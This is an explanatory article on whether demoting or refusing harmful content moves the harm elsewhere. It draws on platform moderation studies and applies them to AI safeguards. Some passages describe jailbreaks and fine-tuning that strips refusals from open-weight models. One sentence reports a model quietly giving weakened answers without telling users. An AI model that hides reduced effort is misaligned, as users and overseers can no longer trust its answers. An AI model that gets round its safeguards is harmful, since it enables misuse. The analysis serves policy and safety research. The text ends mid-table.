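# Suppressing unsafe AI outputs while leaving the capability reachable: does the harm move elsewhere?

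## What it means to suppress an output and leave it reachable

On 25 January 2019 YouTube announced that it would stop recommending some videos that it had no plans to delete. These were "borderline content", which comes close to breaking the site's rules, and videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. YouTube's examples were a phony cure for a serious illness, the claim that the earth is flat, and false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Together, these videos made up less than one per cent of the content on the site. People could still watch them through a link or find them by searching, and a channel's subscribers might still see them recommended. YouTube started with a very small set of videos in the United States and planned to expand the change as its systems became more accurate.

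This is generally called demotion, which means making content, or the output of a computer system, harder to find without removing it. In *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2021) mention two other platforms that do this. Facebook suppresses articles that fact-checkers rate as false, and Reddit keeps "quarantined" communities off its front page. They read YouTube's version as a compromise that lets fringe ideas stay on the platform without YouTube helping to spread them.

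Companies that build AI models do something similar. For example, a developer may make its model refuse or hold back when people ask for help breaking into computer networks, while much the same help remains available by another route. In both cases, the question is whether total harm falls or the harm moves elsewhere.

In AI the suppression takes several forms, and companies combine them:

- Refusal in one interface only. An interface is a route to a model, such as an app, a website or a programming connection (API). OpenAI lets approved security customers meet fewer refusals from its model GPT-6.1 Terra through one of its APIs, while another of its APIs keeps the standard refusals for everybody.
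- Routing to a weaker model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page, automated monitors on the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking.
- Partial answers. Asked for the electrical details of setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, OpenAI's o3 calculated them, whereas the later GPT-5 withheld the numbers and pointed to safety standards.
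- A paywall. An individual who wants OpenAI's relaxed cybersecurity settings needs a paid plan before the company will even check who is asking.
- Access for verified users. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as its public Claude Fable 5 but with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of approved organisations.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), the source of the pyrotechnics example, describes how OpenAI trains a model to give partial answers. During training, each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, r = h × s. A fully unsafe answer gets no reward, however useful it is. A curt refusal gets little because h is low, so the model learns to give as much help as the rules permit and to offer alternatives for the rest. Someone with bad intentions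 would then have to find the missing part elsewhere.

Verifying users has become more common as an alternative to refusing requests outright. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as shifting its focus from restricting what models do to checking who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

Most of these measures are visible to the person they affect, which sets them apart from YouTube's. YouTube did not publish a list of the videos it had demoted, and a viewer who never saw one had no reason to go looking. A refusal, by contrast, tells the user that there is something to look for. (The closest AI counterpart to unseen demotion is probably Claude Fable 5, which at its launch gave weakened answers on frontier AI development without telling the user, as Fortune (2026) reported.)

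### Where the capability remains

All these measures depend on the developer running the model. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can monitor requests and answers, check identities, close accounts, and repair or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights (the mathematical parameters that turn an input into an output) and run the model without the developer's supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that releasing the weights is irreversible, since nobody can recall the copies.

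Both kinds of model are vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past the safeguards. But anyone who has the weights can also change the model itself, most often by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. People have produced thousands of open-weight text models with disabled safeguards this way, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). An open-weight model altered to stop refusing harmful requests is called an uncensored model.

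Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that hosting a model has its own risks, since it can expose users' prompts to the provider and concentrate enforcement in the provider's hands, while downloadable weights let outsiders audit and adapt the model. Commey also thinks that safeguards a skilled and determined attacker can remove may still be worth having, because they can deter people who would misuse a model only if it were easy.

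A capability that a developer suppresses in one product can remain available through the developer's other interfaces, rival providers, or downloadable copies. According to Google's *Safety settings* guide, outside programmers who build on its Gemini models can choose how strictly to filter harassment, hate speech, sexual material and dangerous content, and for Gemini 2.5 and later these filters are off by default. Google always blocks some things, such as content that endangers children, and the models are also trained to be cautious, but two people using the same model through different products can still meet different filters. Safeguards vary more widely between rival providers because each developer picks its own, and no provider is involved when someone runs a downloaded copy.

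Another tool is a substitute only if it does the suppressed task well enough for the person who wants it done. Commey ties adequacy to a particular capability and time horizon, so one model might replace another for finding software flaws but not for carrying out a whole intrusion unaided. There are also more ways to get a substitute than switching apps. Commey's list includes theft of the weights, leaks, access bought through intermediaries, and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Most of these take time or money, and some take considerable skill.

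### Displacement, spillover benefit and the break-even point

Criminologists have long worried that when police clear dealers from one street corner, the dealers move to the next. They call this displacement, and the term also covers changes in time and method. For platforms and AI services, displacement is a rise in a harmful activity elsewhere caused by suppressing it in one place. If suppression instead reduces the activity elsewhere, the reduction is a spillover benefit, as when people who no longer come across a video on one site stop posting it on another.

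The displacement ratio is the rise in harmful use elsewhere divided by the fall where the suppression was applied. Suppose a developer tightens its model's restrictions and harmful uses there fall by 700 a month, while 210 a month reappear on other services. The ratio is 210 / 700 = 0.3, and total harmful use falls by 490 a month.

Total harm can rise even when the number of uses falls, because a use may do more damage where it moves. Suppose the average suppressed use does one unit of harm and each moved use does k units. Total harm then changes by −700 + 210k, so it rises only if k is more than 700 / 210, or about 3.3. In general, the break-even value of k is one divided by the displacement ratio.

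| Uses that reappear elsewhere, out of 700 | Displacement ratio | Total harm rises if each moved use does more than |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.05 | 20 times the harm |
| 210 | 0.3 | 3.3 times the harm |
| 420 | 0.6 | 1.7 times the harm |
| 700 | 1 | the same harm |

When there is a spillover benefit, use elsewhere also falls, so the ratio is negative. Total harm then falls as long as each remaining use elsewhere does no more harm than before.

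The people who move are unlikely to be a random sample of those who met the refusal, so a factor of 3.3 may be less of a margin than it seems. Suppose the 210 moved uses come from the most determined users and did three times the average harm before moving. They then accounted for 630 of the original 700 units of harm, and the developer has eliminated only 70. If each of the moved uses does just 12 per cent more damage in the new place, total harm rises. So k depends on two separate things, who moves and what the new place lets them do, and a low displacement ratio can't show whether total harm fell without some knowledge of both.

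The sum also leaves out the burden on people with legitimate purposes. Anthropic, for example, acknowledges that it tuned Fable 5's safeguards cautiously enough that they catch some harmless requests.

### Measuring against what would have happened

The 700 and the 210 are both differences from what would have happened if the developer had changed nothing, which nobody can observe, so counting before and after is not enough to find them. When a randomised trial is impossible, researchers often estimate what would have happened with an interrupted time series. They take regular measurements, extend the trend from before a dated change past that date, and compare it with what followed.

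The method is common in public health. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, apply it to Italy's January 2005 ban on smoking in public places and estimate that the ban cut hospital admissions for acute coronary events by 11 per cent.

The standard equation, in the form that *Effect size quantification for interrupted time series analysis* uses, is

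E(Yₜ) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Xₜ + β₃(t − c)Xₜ

Here E(Yₜ) is the expected measurement in period t, c is the period in which the change happens, and Xₜ is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. The four coefficients have plain meanings:

- β₀ is the baseline level, where the series starts.
- β₁ is the baseline trend, how much it rises or falls each period before the change.
- β₂ is the level change, a one-time jump when the change arrives.
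- β₃ is the trend change, the difference between the old slope and the new one.

Setting Xₜ to 0 throughout gives the course the series would have taken undisturbed.

In an invented example, members of a forum share 1,000 links to a certain kind of video in week 0, and the number grows by 10 a week. In week 20, the video site demotes these videos, and members share 1,100 links instead of the 1,200 expected from the earlier trend. The number then falls by 5 a week. The level change is −100 links, and the trend change is −15 links a week. By week 30, members share 1,050 links, 250 fewer than the 1,300 expected from the earlier trend. Comparing only the averages would miss nearly all of this, because the mean is 1,095 for weeks 0 to 19 and 1,075 for weeks 20 to 30.

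The level change is easy to misread. Some researchers, including Lopez Bernal and colleagues, write the last term with t instead of (t − c). *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses* (Wang, Nonzee and colleagues, 2024) shows that this doesn't change the fitted lines, but it makes β₂ the gap between the two lines at week 0. On the forum that gap is +200, so someone who read β₂ as the level change would report an increase of 200 instead of the actual drop of 100. *Design and statistical analysis reporting among interrupted time series studies* reviewed research on the use of medicines and found this mistake in 15 of the 60 studies that set out their model and explained the coefficients.

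Lopez Bernal and colleagues also want researchers to decide before looking at the data whether they expect a jump, a new slope or both, because those who choose afterwards will sometimes mistake noise for an effect.

A bigger weakness is that other changes happen at around the same time. On 1 February 2019, one week after announcing the demotion, YouTube removed a feature that automatically posted video makers' uploads to Twitter. The share of tweets with YouTube links dropped sharply, for reasons unrelated to recommendations. An analyst who only counted conspiracy links on Twitter could easily have attributed that drop to the demotion.

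The remedy is a comparison series that responds to the same outside events but not to the change under study. Buntain and colleagues used videos from mainstream news channels. Suppose that on the invented forum, links to cooking videos, which were shared in similar numbers, also fell in week 20, to 60 below their earlier trend. Something else probably reduced links to both kinds of video by about 60, so the demotion would account for only about 40 of the 100-link drop. *Are We in Control?* (Manca, Mackay and Lewsey, 2026) tested several ways of using a comparison series on simulated data and found that modelling the difference between the two series, as in this example, was among the most robust.

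It is hard to find a comparison series that the change didn't affect. When a recommendation system drops one video, it shows another in its place, so the comparison videos may gain from the demotion and make it look more effective than it was.

To detect displacement, researchers need such a series at the destination as well as at the source. For links on Twitter and Reddit, they could build one from public posts. No such record exists for requests to a model on somebody's own computer, and so far nobody seems to have measured displacement from an AI service with comparable care. That leaves room for three different views. One is that demotion reduces harm on other services too, because most people share what they happen to see and few search for what they missed. Another is that suppression pushes the harm into places no provider monitors, where the people who bother to move can do more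 damage. The third is that content ranking is a poor guide to AI models, because recommendation systems show people videos they didn't ask for, whereas a person who asks a model for something harmful already knows what to ask for.

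## The view that demotion reduces harm on other services too

The case for demotion starts with the many people who come across harmful material without looking for it. They open a video site to watch something else, and the site queues a conspiracy video next. Buntain and colleagues suggest that YouTube's recommendations may be the main way such videos reach people who would not otherwise see them. *From Election to Insurrection*, a report by the campaign group Avaaz, describes a similar pattern on Facebook, where harmless posts draw people to a page and false stories from that page then appear in their news feeds. When a platform stops showing these people the material, few of them will look for it elsewhere.

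Demotion can reduce viewing on other services even if a few viewers move there, because people who no longer come across a video by accident don't post links to it. Suppose demotion ends 1,000 viewings of a video a week. In 900 cases, the site would have shown it to someone who hadn't looked for it. In the other 100, the viewer resents the change and watches on a rival site, so the displacement ratio is 0.1. But suppose one in five of the 900 accidental viewers would have posted a link on another service, and each link would have led to one viewing there. Demotion then adds 100 viewings elsewhere but prevents 180, so the ratio becomes −0.08, a small spillover benefit.

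The result depends on how many of the lost viewings were accidental. If only 500 were, and the other 500 moved, viewing elsewhere would rise by 400. Munger and Phillips, whose work Buntain and colleagues discuss, think far-right videos do well on YouTube because an audience wants them and traditional media don't supply them. If they are right, recommendations matter less than defenders of demotion suppose.

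Demotion may also reduce harm on other services by discouraging people from making the material, since a video that is never made can't spread on any platform. Buntain and colleagues point out that a channel that depends on conspiracy videos earns less when its audience shrinks, while other channels benefit from the recommendations it loses.

Deletion would cut the audience further, but it can make a video famous. This is the Streisand effect, which gets its name from the singer Barbra Streisand, whose attempt to keep pictures of her Malibu house off a public website brought them far more viewers. Buntain and colleagues worry that deletion feeds anti-establishment stories and so speeds up the spread of what a platform wanted to stop. The maker of a demoted video has a weaker grievance, since anyone can still watch it. (They add that a platform that is secretive about what it demotes may still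 face accusations of censorship.)

Bans seem to provoke some people. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) followed almost 17,000 regular members of 15 communities that Reddit closed in 2020, using software to score how toxic, or offensive, their comments were. Over the next seven months, 15.6 per cent of them posted nothing on Reddit. In 14 of the 15 communities, those who left had been more toxic than those who stayed. The people who stayed became 6.6 per cent less toxic on average, but five per cent of users became over 70 per cent more toxic than before. The study had no demoted group for comparison, so it can't show that demotion would have provoked fewer people.

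### Small obstacles on Reddit

Defenders of demotion also think that small obstacles stop people who were never very determined. Designers call this "design friction", a deliberate difficulty that makes users pause before they act. Reddit's quarantine consists almost entirely of such friction. Reddit removes a quarantined community from its search results, recommendations and page of popular posts. Visitors with the direct address see a warning and must click to continue, after which they can read and post as before.

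Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit*, studied two of the largest communities that Reddit has quarantined. Reddit quarantined r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum with over 250,000 subscribers, in September 2018, and r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump forum with over 750,000 subscribers, in June 2019. The researchers collected about 11 million posts from the 180 days before and after each quarantine, divided them into ten-day periods and fitted an interrupted time series. They counted users as newcomers if they had not posted in the community earlier in the data, which included an extra 30 days at the start. They measured hateful language using lists of 1,300 misogynistic terms for r/TheRedPill and 100 racist terms for r/The_Donald.

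To allow for changes across Reddit as a whole, they ran the same analysis on 100 comparison communities for each forum, chosen because a large proportion of the forum's members also posted there.

| Level change at the quarantine | r/TheRedPill | r/The_Donald |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | −79.5% | −58.2% |
| All posts | −52.4% | +3.7% |
| Use of hateful terms | no significant change | no significant change |

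The model for the first two rows uses a logarithmic scale, so its coefficient of −0.873 for newcomers to r/The_Donald means that the forum attracted about 42 per cent (e^−0.873) of the newcomers expected from its earlier trend. The researchers found no Streisand effect, although people had discussed both quarantines widely on Reddit, which could have drawn in the curious. The small rise in posts on r/The_Donald was within the range of the comparison communities, and some of it was probably members talking about the quarantine.

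Existing members behaved much as before. Reddit had hoped that a quarantine would push communities to police themselves, and it told r/TheRedPill's moderators that it would lift theirs only if they showed a lasting reduction in misogyny. The number of posts there halved, but the remaining ones were no less misogynistic.

Trujillo and Cresci (2022), in *Make Reddit Great Again*, studied the same quarantine of r/The_Donald and found that comments there fell to 10.7 per cent below forecast, and those of its core users to 27 per cent below. This probably differs from the 3.7 per cent rise because Chandrasekharan and colleagues estimated the jump at the moment of the quarantine, whereas Trujillo and Cresci averaged over the months that followed and saw a burst of activity for about two days, then a decline. Among core users, the share of severely toxic comments dropped at first, then rose above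 its level before the quarantine.

The Reddit evidence supports the argument about small obstacles for people who had not yet joined the communities, but it gives little reason to expect that demotion changes the behavior of existing members. Chandrasekharan and colleagues also could not tell how much of the effect came from hiding the communities and how much from the warning page.

### Facebook's repeat offenders

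Facebook reduces the distribution of pages, groups and websites that repeatedly share false information, so their posts appear lower in people's news feeds. According to Facebook's *Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation* (2021), the aim is for fewer people to see misinformation on its apps. A Facebook employee told a journalist that two "strikes" from fact-checkers within 90 days could trigger the measure.

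Vincent, Théro and Shabayek (2022), in *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites*, could not see view counts, so they measured engagement (likes, shares and comments). They found downranked groups by searching for administrators who had posted Facebook's notice to complain about it. In 81 such groups, median engagement per post was 16 per cent lower in the 30 days after the notice than in the 30 days before. That comparison does not account for any earlier trend, and groups that complain in public may be unusual. But in a separate set of 138 groups drawn from fact-checkers' records, engagement per post was 31 per cent lower while they had two strikes in force than at other times.

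Websites lost more. For 275 sites with at least two false articles, the median drop in engagement per article was 41 per cent, and a second set of 168 mostly smaller sites gave 47 per cent. (Vincent heads Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation that supplied some of the data and has Facebook as a customer.)

These results fit poorly with the argument about incentives. The 81 groups knew about the penalty and hardly changed what they did. Their median output fell from 14.4 to 11.9 posts a day, which could be due to chance, and untrustworthy sites made up ten per cent of their links both before and after. A month may be too short for anybody to lose interest. Websites that depend on advertising may also be more sensitive to a smaller audience than groups are, but Vincent and colleagues tested posting behaviour only for groups.

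Total engagement with the groups also did not fall over 2021, although each post did worse while the penalty applied. The penalty is temporary, and an administrator can help to lift it by deleting the offending post. To shrink the audience, then, a platform has to keep demoting, and a rule that people can escape so easily may not shrink it for long.

### Did the activity turn up somewhere else?

Nearly all of these figures cover only the targeted platform or community, so a critic can fairly object that the missing newcomers may have joined another forum and that Facebook's lost readers may have found the same articles on Twitter.

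Defenders of demotion would reply that people who never came across r/The_Donald had no reason to look for a replacement, and that its members could stay where they were. Some evidence supports this. Chandrasekharan and colleagues read the announcements that moderators pinned to the top of each forum in the six months after its quarantine. None told r/TheRedPill's members to move, but one on r/The_Donald, in November 2019, asked members to bookmark an outside website. When the researchers ended their analysis before that announcement, the number of newcomers still fell by about 60 per cent, so the announcement can't explain the drop.

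Displaced members would most likely have gone to the comparison communities. The number of newcomers fell significantly in 89 of the 100 communities matched to r/TheRedPill and 63 of the 100 matched to r/The_Donald. Posting fell significantly in 60 and 26 of them, respectively, and rose significantly in only nine of those matched to r/The_Donald. Chandrasekharan and colleagues take this as early evidence that the quarantines also reduced activity in neighbouring communities, which would be a spillover benefit.

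But the neighbouring communities can't serve as an unaffected comparison if the quarantine also changed activity in them. If something else was reducing activity across Reddit, their declines were not a benefit of the quarantine. If the quarantine caused the declines, the comparison understates its effect on the two forums. Either way, a large move into these communities looks unlikely.

Trujillo and Cresci tracked r/The_Donald's core users across the rest of Reddit. After the quarantine, these users made 17.9 per cent fewer comments there than forecast, and 14.5 per cent fewer of them commented on a given day. They started about as many new threads as expected. The proportion of their comments that were severely toxic fell by about two per cent, which is barely distinguishable from no change. However, among the news links they posted outside the forum, the share from outlets with poor records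 for accuracy rose from 67 to 72 per cent.

Members who commented less on Reddit could have commented more on other websites, but neither team measured that. Vincent and colleagues come closer to measuring displacement because they had Twitter figures for the websites they studied. Engagement with those sites rose on both Facebook and Twitter until mid-2020, then declined. If Facebook's policy had sent large numbers of readers to Twitter, sharing there would probably have held up while sharing on Facebook fell. The parallel decline makes displacement on that scale unlikely, but it also suggests that something other than Facebook's policy caused the fall on both platforms. A small shift in either direction would not show up, because the figures average all the sites together regardless of when Facebook demoted each one.

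The most direct evidence for this view comes from YouTube. Buntain and colleagues found that sharing of conspiracy videos trended downwards on both Twitter and Reddit after the 2019 change, although sharing from conspiracy channels as a whole rose on Reddit.

### The AI version

For AI models, the view depends mainly on the idea that small obstacles discourage misuse. As Commey points out, removable safeguards can still deter casual misuse. The argument is that most people use a model without modifying it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users "will not have the skill or incentive to remove safeguards", although highly motivated attackers remain a concern.

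*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate this effect for hosted models. A developer pays testers to get past its safeguards and records how long they need. Experts estimate how much time novices would be willing to spend on causing harm. Combining the two gives an estimate of how many people would give up. Suppose 1,000 people would ask a model to write a blackmail letter if it complied immediately, 300 would spend an hour getting around a refusal, and 20 would spend a week. A safeguard that takes an hour to evade would then stop 700 of them, even though specialists would consider it weak.

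Clymer and colleagues compare the result with the risk if the developer had never offered the model. This comparison matters for displacement because, if another model will write the letter in five minutes, few of the 700 have to give up, and the safeguard has prevented much less harm than the sum suggests.

Some developers of open-weight models make the same argument about their own products. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, accepts that it can't prevent all misuse but says that "layers of mitigation can help to prevent widespread misuse". It filters sexual images out of the training data, trains the model further to suppress non-consensual sexual images of real people and images of child abuse, and supplies filters to those who run it. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports a test by an outside firm, Cinder, using nearly 4,000 prompts. The further training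 had reduced the models' vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 per cent, and the released models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight image models.

The company expects these measures, together with moderation by the sites that host models, to reduce the amount of unlawful material online. This would be a spillover benefit much like YouTube's, since an image that nobody generates can't circulate on social media. But Cinder counted only what the models produced. It didn't measure how many people gave up or used a different model, or how well the safeguards hold up when somebody retrains the model to remove them. Black Forest Labs expects such retraining to take more expertise, data and computing power than with other models.

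That obstacle has been shrinking, at least for text models. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model used to take time and deep expertise, but the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported in May that it had become far easier and more popular within a few months. Once one person publishes an altered model, everyone else only has to find it and run it. The argument from small obstacles therefore depends on how many casual misusers even that much effort would deter.

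## The view that suppression pushes harm to less supervised places

Small obstacles mostly stop people who aren't very determined. The opposing view is that when a platform acts against its most committed users, they may move to a site with weaker rules and meet others who left for the same reason. Harm then falls on the original platform but continues where platforms, researchers and the police find it harder to monitor.

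*Banned* (Mitts, 2021) traces much of the dispute to two definitions of success. Supporters of bans look at how much extremist activity disappears from the platform that imposes them, while critics look at the internet as a whole. The critics point out that Facebook and Twitter had banned many far-right accounts in the months before the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021, but activists still promoted the event on Gab, 4chan and Parler, which had few rules against such material.

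Mitts later wrote a book, *Safe Havens for Hate*, which follows 114 militant and hate organisations across 67 platforms. Olaizola Rosenblat (2025), in *Whack-a-Mole No More*, a review of the book, explains that these groups don't simply go wherever moderation is weakest. They want a site that tolerates their material and still has a large audience. They also recruit among people who resent the bigger platforms for expelling them. (Olaizola Rosenblat doubts one of the book's main measures. Mitts judges how strict a platform is by counting the kinds of content its written rules forbid, but platforms often fail to enforce their own rules.)

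How much harm continues elsewhere depends on how many people move, how active they are after moving, and how harmful their activity becomes. People on both sides tend to cite whichever of these supports them. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members who each post ten messages a week, and five per cent of the messages are abusive, which makes 500 abusive messages a week. The platform closes the forum, and 300 members move to a new site, where they each post 15 messages a week and eight per cent are abusive. Each of them now posts 50 per cent more messages, and the share that is abusive is 60 per cent higher, but the total falls to 360 abusive messages a week because fewer people are posting.

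### Two forums that moved to their own websites

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) measured all three quantities for two Reddit communities. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, in November 2017. In February 2020 it removed several moderators of r/The_Donald and stopped most members from posting there. Members of both forums moved to websites their leaders had set up.

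The researchers collected posts from the 120 days before and after each measure, left out the 15 days on either side of it, and fitted an interrupted time series model. The table compares each jump with the level expected from the earlier trend.

| Level change after the move | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers per day | −36% | −96% |
| Active users per day | −63% | −81% |
| Posts per day | −54% | −55% |
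| Posts per active user | +31% | +123% |

The average in the last row rose because the less active members stayed behind. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found 8,651 people from r/The_Donald who had kept the same username when they moved. While still on Reddit, these people averaged 127 posts each over the 120 days, against 37 for the forum as a whole. After moving, a typical one posted about 43 per cent less. So the most committed members did move, as the critics say, but moving made them less active.

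The evidence on toxicity is more worrying. Among posts that mentioned r/The_Donald's favourite targets, such as Democrats and communists, the share that software classified as toxic rose by 42 per cent at the time of the move. Among people with matching usernames who wrote at least one toxic post both before and after the move, it rose by about 32 per cent, so the departure of milder members can't be the whole explanation. Members also used "we" and "us" more often, which the researchers treat as a sign of stronger group identity. On the Incels site, toxicity did not change significantly.

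A 54 per cent drop in posts and a 42 per cent rise in the toxic share would together have cut the number of toxic posts about these targets by roughly a third. The number probably fell further, because members also mentioned the targets less often. But nobody knows how toxic posts translate into harm offline. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say they can't tell whether halving a community's posts would be worthwhile if each member became ten per cent more toxic. A count of toxic posts would also miss a small group that planned violence in polite language.

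### How many people move

The share of people who move seems to depend heavily on the community. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) compared two Reddit forums whose members moved to Voat, a Reddit lookalike with very little moderation that closed in December 2020. Reddit banned FatPeopleHate, where members mocked pictures of overweight people, in June 2015. In September 2018 it banned GreatAwakening, a forum for QAnon, the theory that a cabal of powerful child abusers conspired against Donald Trump.

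Monti and colleagues counted how many more people than usual joined the matching Voat community in the six months after each ban, and assumed that these extra people came from Reddit. They then used usernames found on both sites to estimate how many of them had also left Reddit.

| Estimated share of the forum's users | GreatAwakening | FatPeopleHate |
|---|---|---|
| Joined Voat | 49% | 19% |
| Joined Voat and left Reddit | 20% | 4% |
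| Left Reddit without joining Voat | 22% | 16% |

The researchers think the conspiracy theory mattered more to its followers' identity, whereas mocking strangers was a casual activity. The surviving friendships fit this explanation. Among people with matching usernames, 16.7 per cent of the connections between GreatAwakening users reappeared on Voat, compared with 9.4 per cent for FatPeopleHate, which was no more than chance would produce.

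However, changes in Voat between the two bans could explain part of the difference. It was tiny in 2015, but by 2018 it had many more users and several QAnon communities that newcomers could join. The estimate also includes anyone who discovered Voat through news about the bans.

The last row of the table suggests that over half of the people who left Reddit after the GreatAwakening ban, and about four in five of those who left after the FatPeopleHate ban, never joined Voat. Leaving one site is therefore weak evidence that someone joined another. Cima and colleagues describe the departure of toxic users after Reddit's 2020 bans as "a form of displacement", but they did not track anyone off Reddit. In their data, about 24 per cent of r/The_Donald's core users left Reddit, compared with ten per cent for the left-wing forum r/ChapoTrapHouse. Many of the r/The_Donald users already had another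 website to move to, so some displacement is likely, but the study can't show how much.

Audiences seem to move to other platforms less readily than members do. Britain First, a hate group, had over 1.8 million followers on Facebook before it was banned there in 2018. According to Mitts, it never attracted as many on Gab or Telegram. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) reports that online attention to influencers fell overall after they were deplatformed, but warns that people often move to less public services such as Telegram, where their activity is harder to track.

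The best evidence that people do move comes from Parler, a social network popular with the far right. Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021, after the Capitol riot, and it stayed offline until 25 February. In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) used browsing records from people the research company Nielsen pays to let it track their devices. The records include people who read without posting, whom most studies miss.

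They compared 344 Parler users with 652 similar people who used other fringe sites, using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first. Parler users' daily chance of visiting Parler fell by 7.4 percentage points on computers and 17.6 points on phones, while their chance of visiting another fringe site rose by 10.9 and 15.9 points. The displacement ratios are therefore about 1.5 and 0.9. Both are rough because the samples were small and the same person could visit several sites in a day. The overall chance of visiting any fringe site did not change significantly.

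This is close to complete displacement. But Parler users moved from one lightly moderated site to another, so they lost little supervision, and they couldn't stay on Parler after it shut down. The study also measured visits, not what people read or wrote. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that closing a single fringe site doesn't work, and suggest acting against several at once. Parler later tightened its own rules, and *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that its existing users became less toxic, although some people moved to other fringe sites.

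Use of fringe sites can also rise without anyone leaving the original platform. *Deplatforming Donald Trump influences platform migration between Twitter and alternative sites* (Wei and Yang, 2025) examined the browsing of 12,400 Twitter users in the United States. After Twitter banned Trump on 8 January 2021, their page views on alternative sites such as Gab and Breitbart jumped by about six per cent, then gradually declined. Those who started visiting these sites more did not use Twitter noticeably less, so counting only the people who quit Twitter would have missed the increase.

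### What happens after people arrive

Critics argue that a ban can make people who move to other platforms more extreme, because they feel rejected or unjustly treated. Mitts tested this on Gab, a social network with almost no moderation. She identified 30,444 Gab users who also had Twitter accounts and used software to detect when Twitter suspended them. After being suspended, users posted more hate speech on Gab, compared with those Twitter had not suspended. According to Tech Policy Press' *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate*, Mitts's book adds that suspended users also engaged more with material from the Oath Keepers, an American militia. All of these people were already on Gab, so the findings don't show how many people move after a ban.

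Users suspended from Twitter, however, seem to have taken their old habits to Gettr, a Twitter lookalike, and may not have become more active overall. Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023), in *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media*, compared 454 verified Gettr users whom Twitter had suspended with 1,588 who still used both sites. On an average day, 53 per cent of the suspended users were active on Gettr, against ten per cent of the others, but 69 per cent of the others were active on Twitter.

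They were not significantly more toxic than the others on Gettr, either. Their median post scored 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 for the others. The people who used both sites were more toxic on Twitter, where their median score was 0.09. Mekacher and colleagues suggest that Twitter gave them political opponents to abuse, while almost everyone on Gettr agreed with them. Less abuse does not necessarily make a site harmless. The researchers also found that the structure of Gettr's Portuguese-language network changed before the January 2023 riots in Brasília.

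People who move to another platform can also affect those already there. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) examines six Voat communities devoted to ordinary subjects such as jokes, gaming and technology, across four waves of Reddit bans between 2015 and 2020. The communities' average toxicity score doubled from about 0.12 in late 2015 to 0.24 in mid-2018, then levelled off at around 0.25.

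Few newcomers became central to these communities. In a typical month, only 3.3 per cent had as many connections as the best-connected tenth of existing users. Tomašević and colleagues think the newcomers changed the communities through their numbers instead. They made up 60 to 80 per cent of active users in most periods, and until 2018 they increasingly talked to one another and ignored the established members. After that, the two groups mixed more, but many established members had arrived after earlier bans, and the toxic style had become normal. Removing only the most prominent offenders would have changed little.

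The study can't show that Reddit's bans caused the rise. It counts everyone who first posted after a ban as a "newcomer", whether or not they came from Reddit. The turning points in toxicity were scattered across the years and did not line up with the bans, and a site with so little moderation might have become toxic anyway. Comparison with Reddit gives the causal claim some support, because toxicity stayed flat in Reddit's joke forum while it doubled in Voat's. But Voat's technology forum was only slightly more toxic than Reddit's. The joke forums also differed greatly in size. Voat's had about 43,000 users in its entire existence, while Reddit's averaged 250,000 a month.

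Monti and colleagues found a similar rise in the communities that re-formed on Voat. The share of toxic comments rose from 28 per cent on Reddit to 36 per cent on Voat for GreatAwakening, and from 25 to 35 per cent for FatPeopleHate. Most people posted less after moving, but the most active one per cent of those who left Reddit for the new GreatAwakening posted even more than before. These users, whom Monti and colleagues call "zealots", drove much of the new community's growth. No such group appeared among FatPeopleHate's users.

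### Bans and demotion compared

Nearly all of this evidence comes from bans, shutdowns and restrictions on posting. People notice these measures and have to go elsewhere if they want to continue. Demotion, by contrast, often goes unnoticed and leaves the material where it was.

While Reddit had r/The_Donald under quarantine, the subreddit's moderators advertised a backup website, but members left in large numbers only when Reddit stopped them from posting, eight months after the quarantine began. Still, the quarantine gave the moderators a reason to prepare, which probably made the later move easier.

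Horta Ribeiro and colleagues attribute each community's drop in newcomers after the move to the loss of Reddit's huge audience, and r/The_Donald's increased toxicity to the loss of Reddit's moderation. A demoted community loses much of the audience but remains under the platform's rules, so demotion should bring most of the drop in newcomers with less of the increase in toxicity.

Only one study, *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (Ahmed, 2026), compares the two measures directly, and its numbers are small. Ahmed counted posts and other interactions in the matching Voat communities during the 90 days before and after Reddit acted.

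| Reddit's measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
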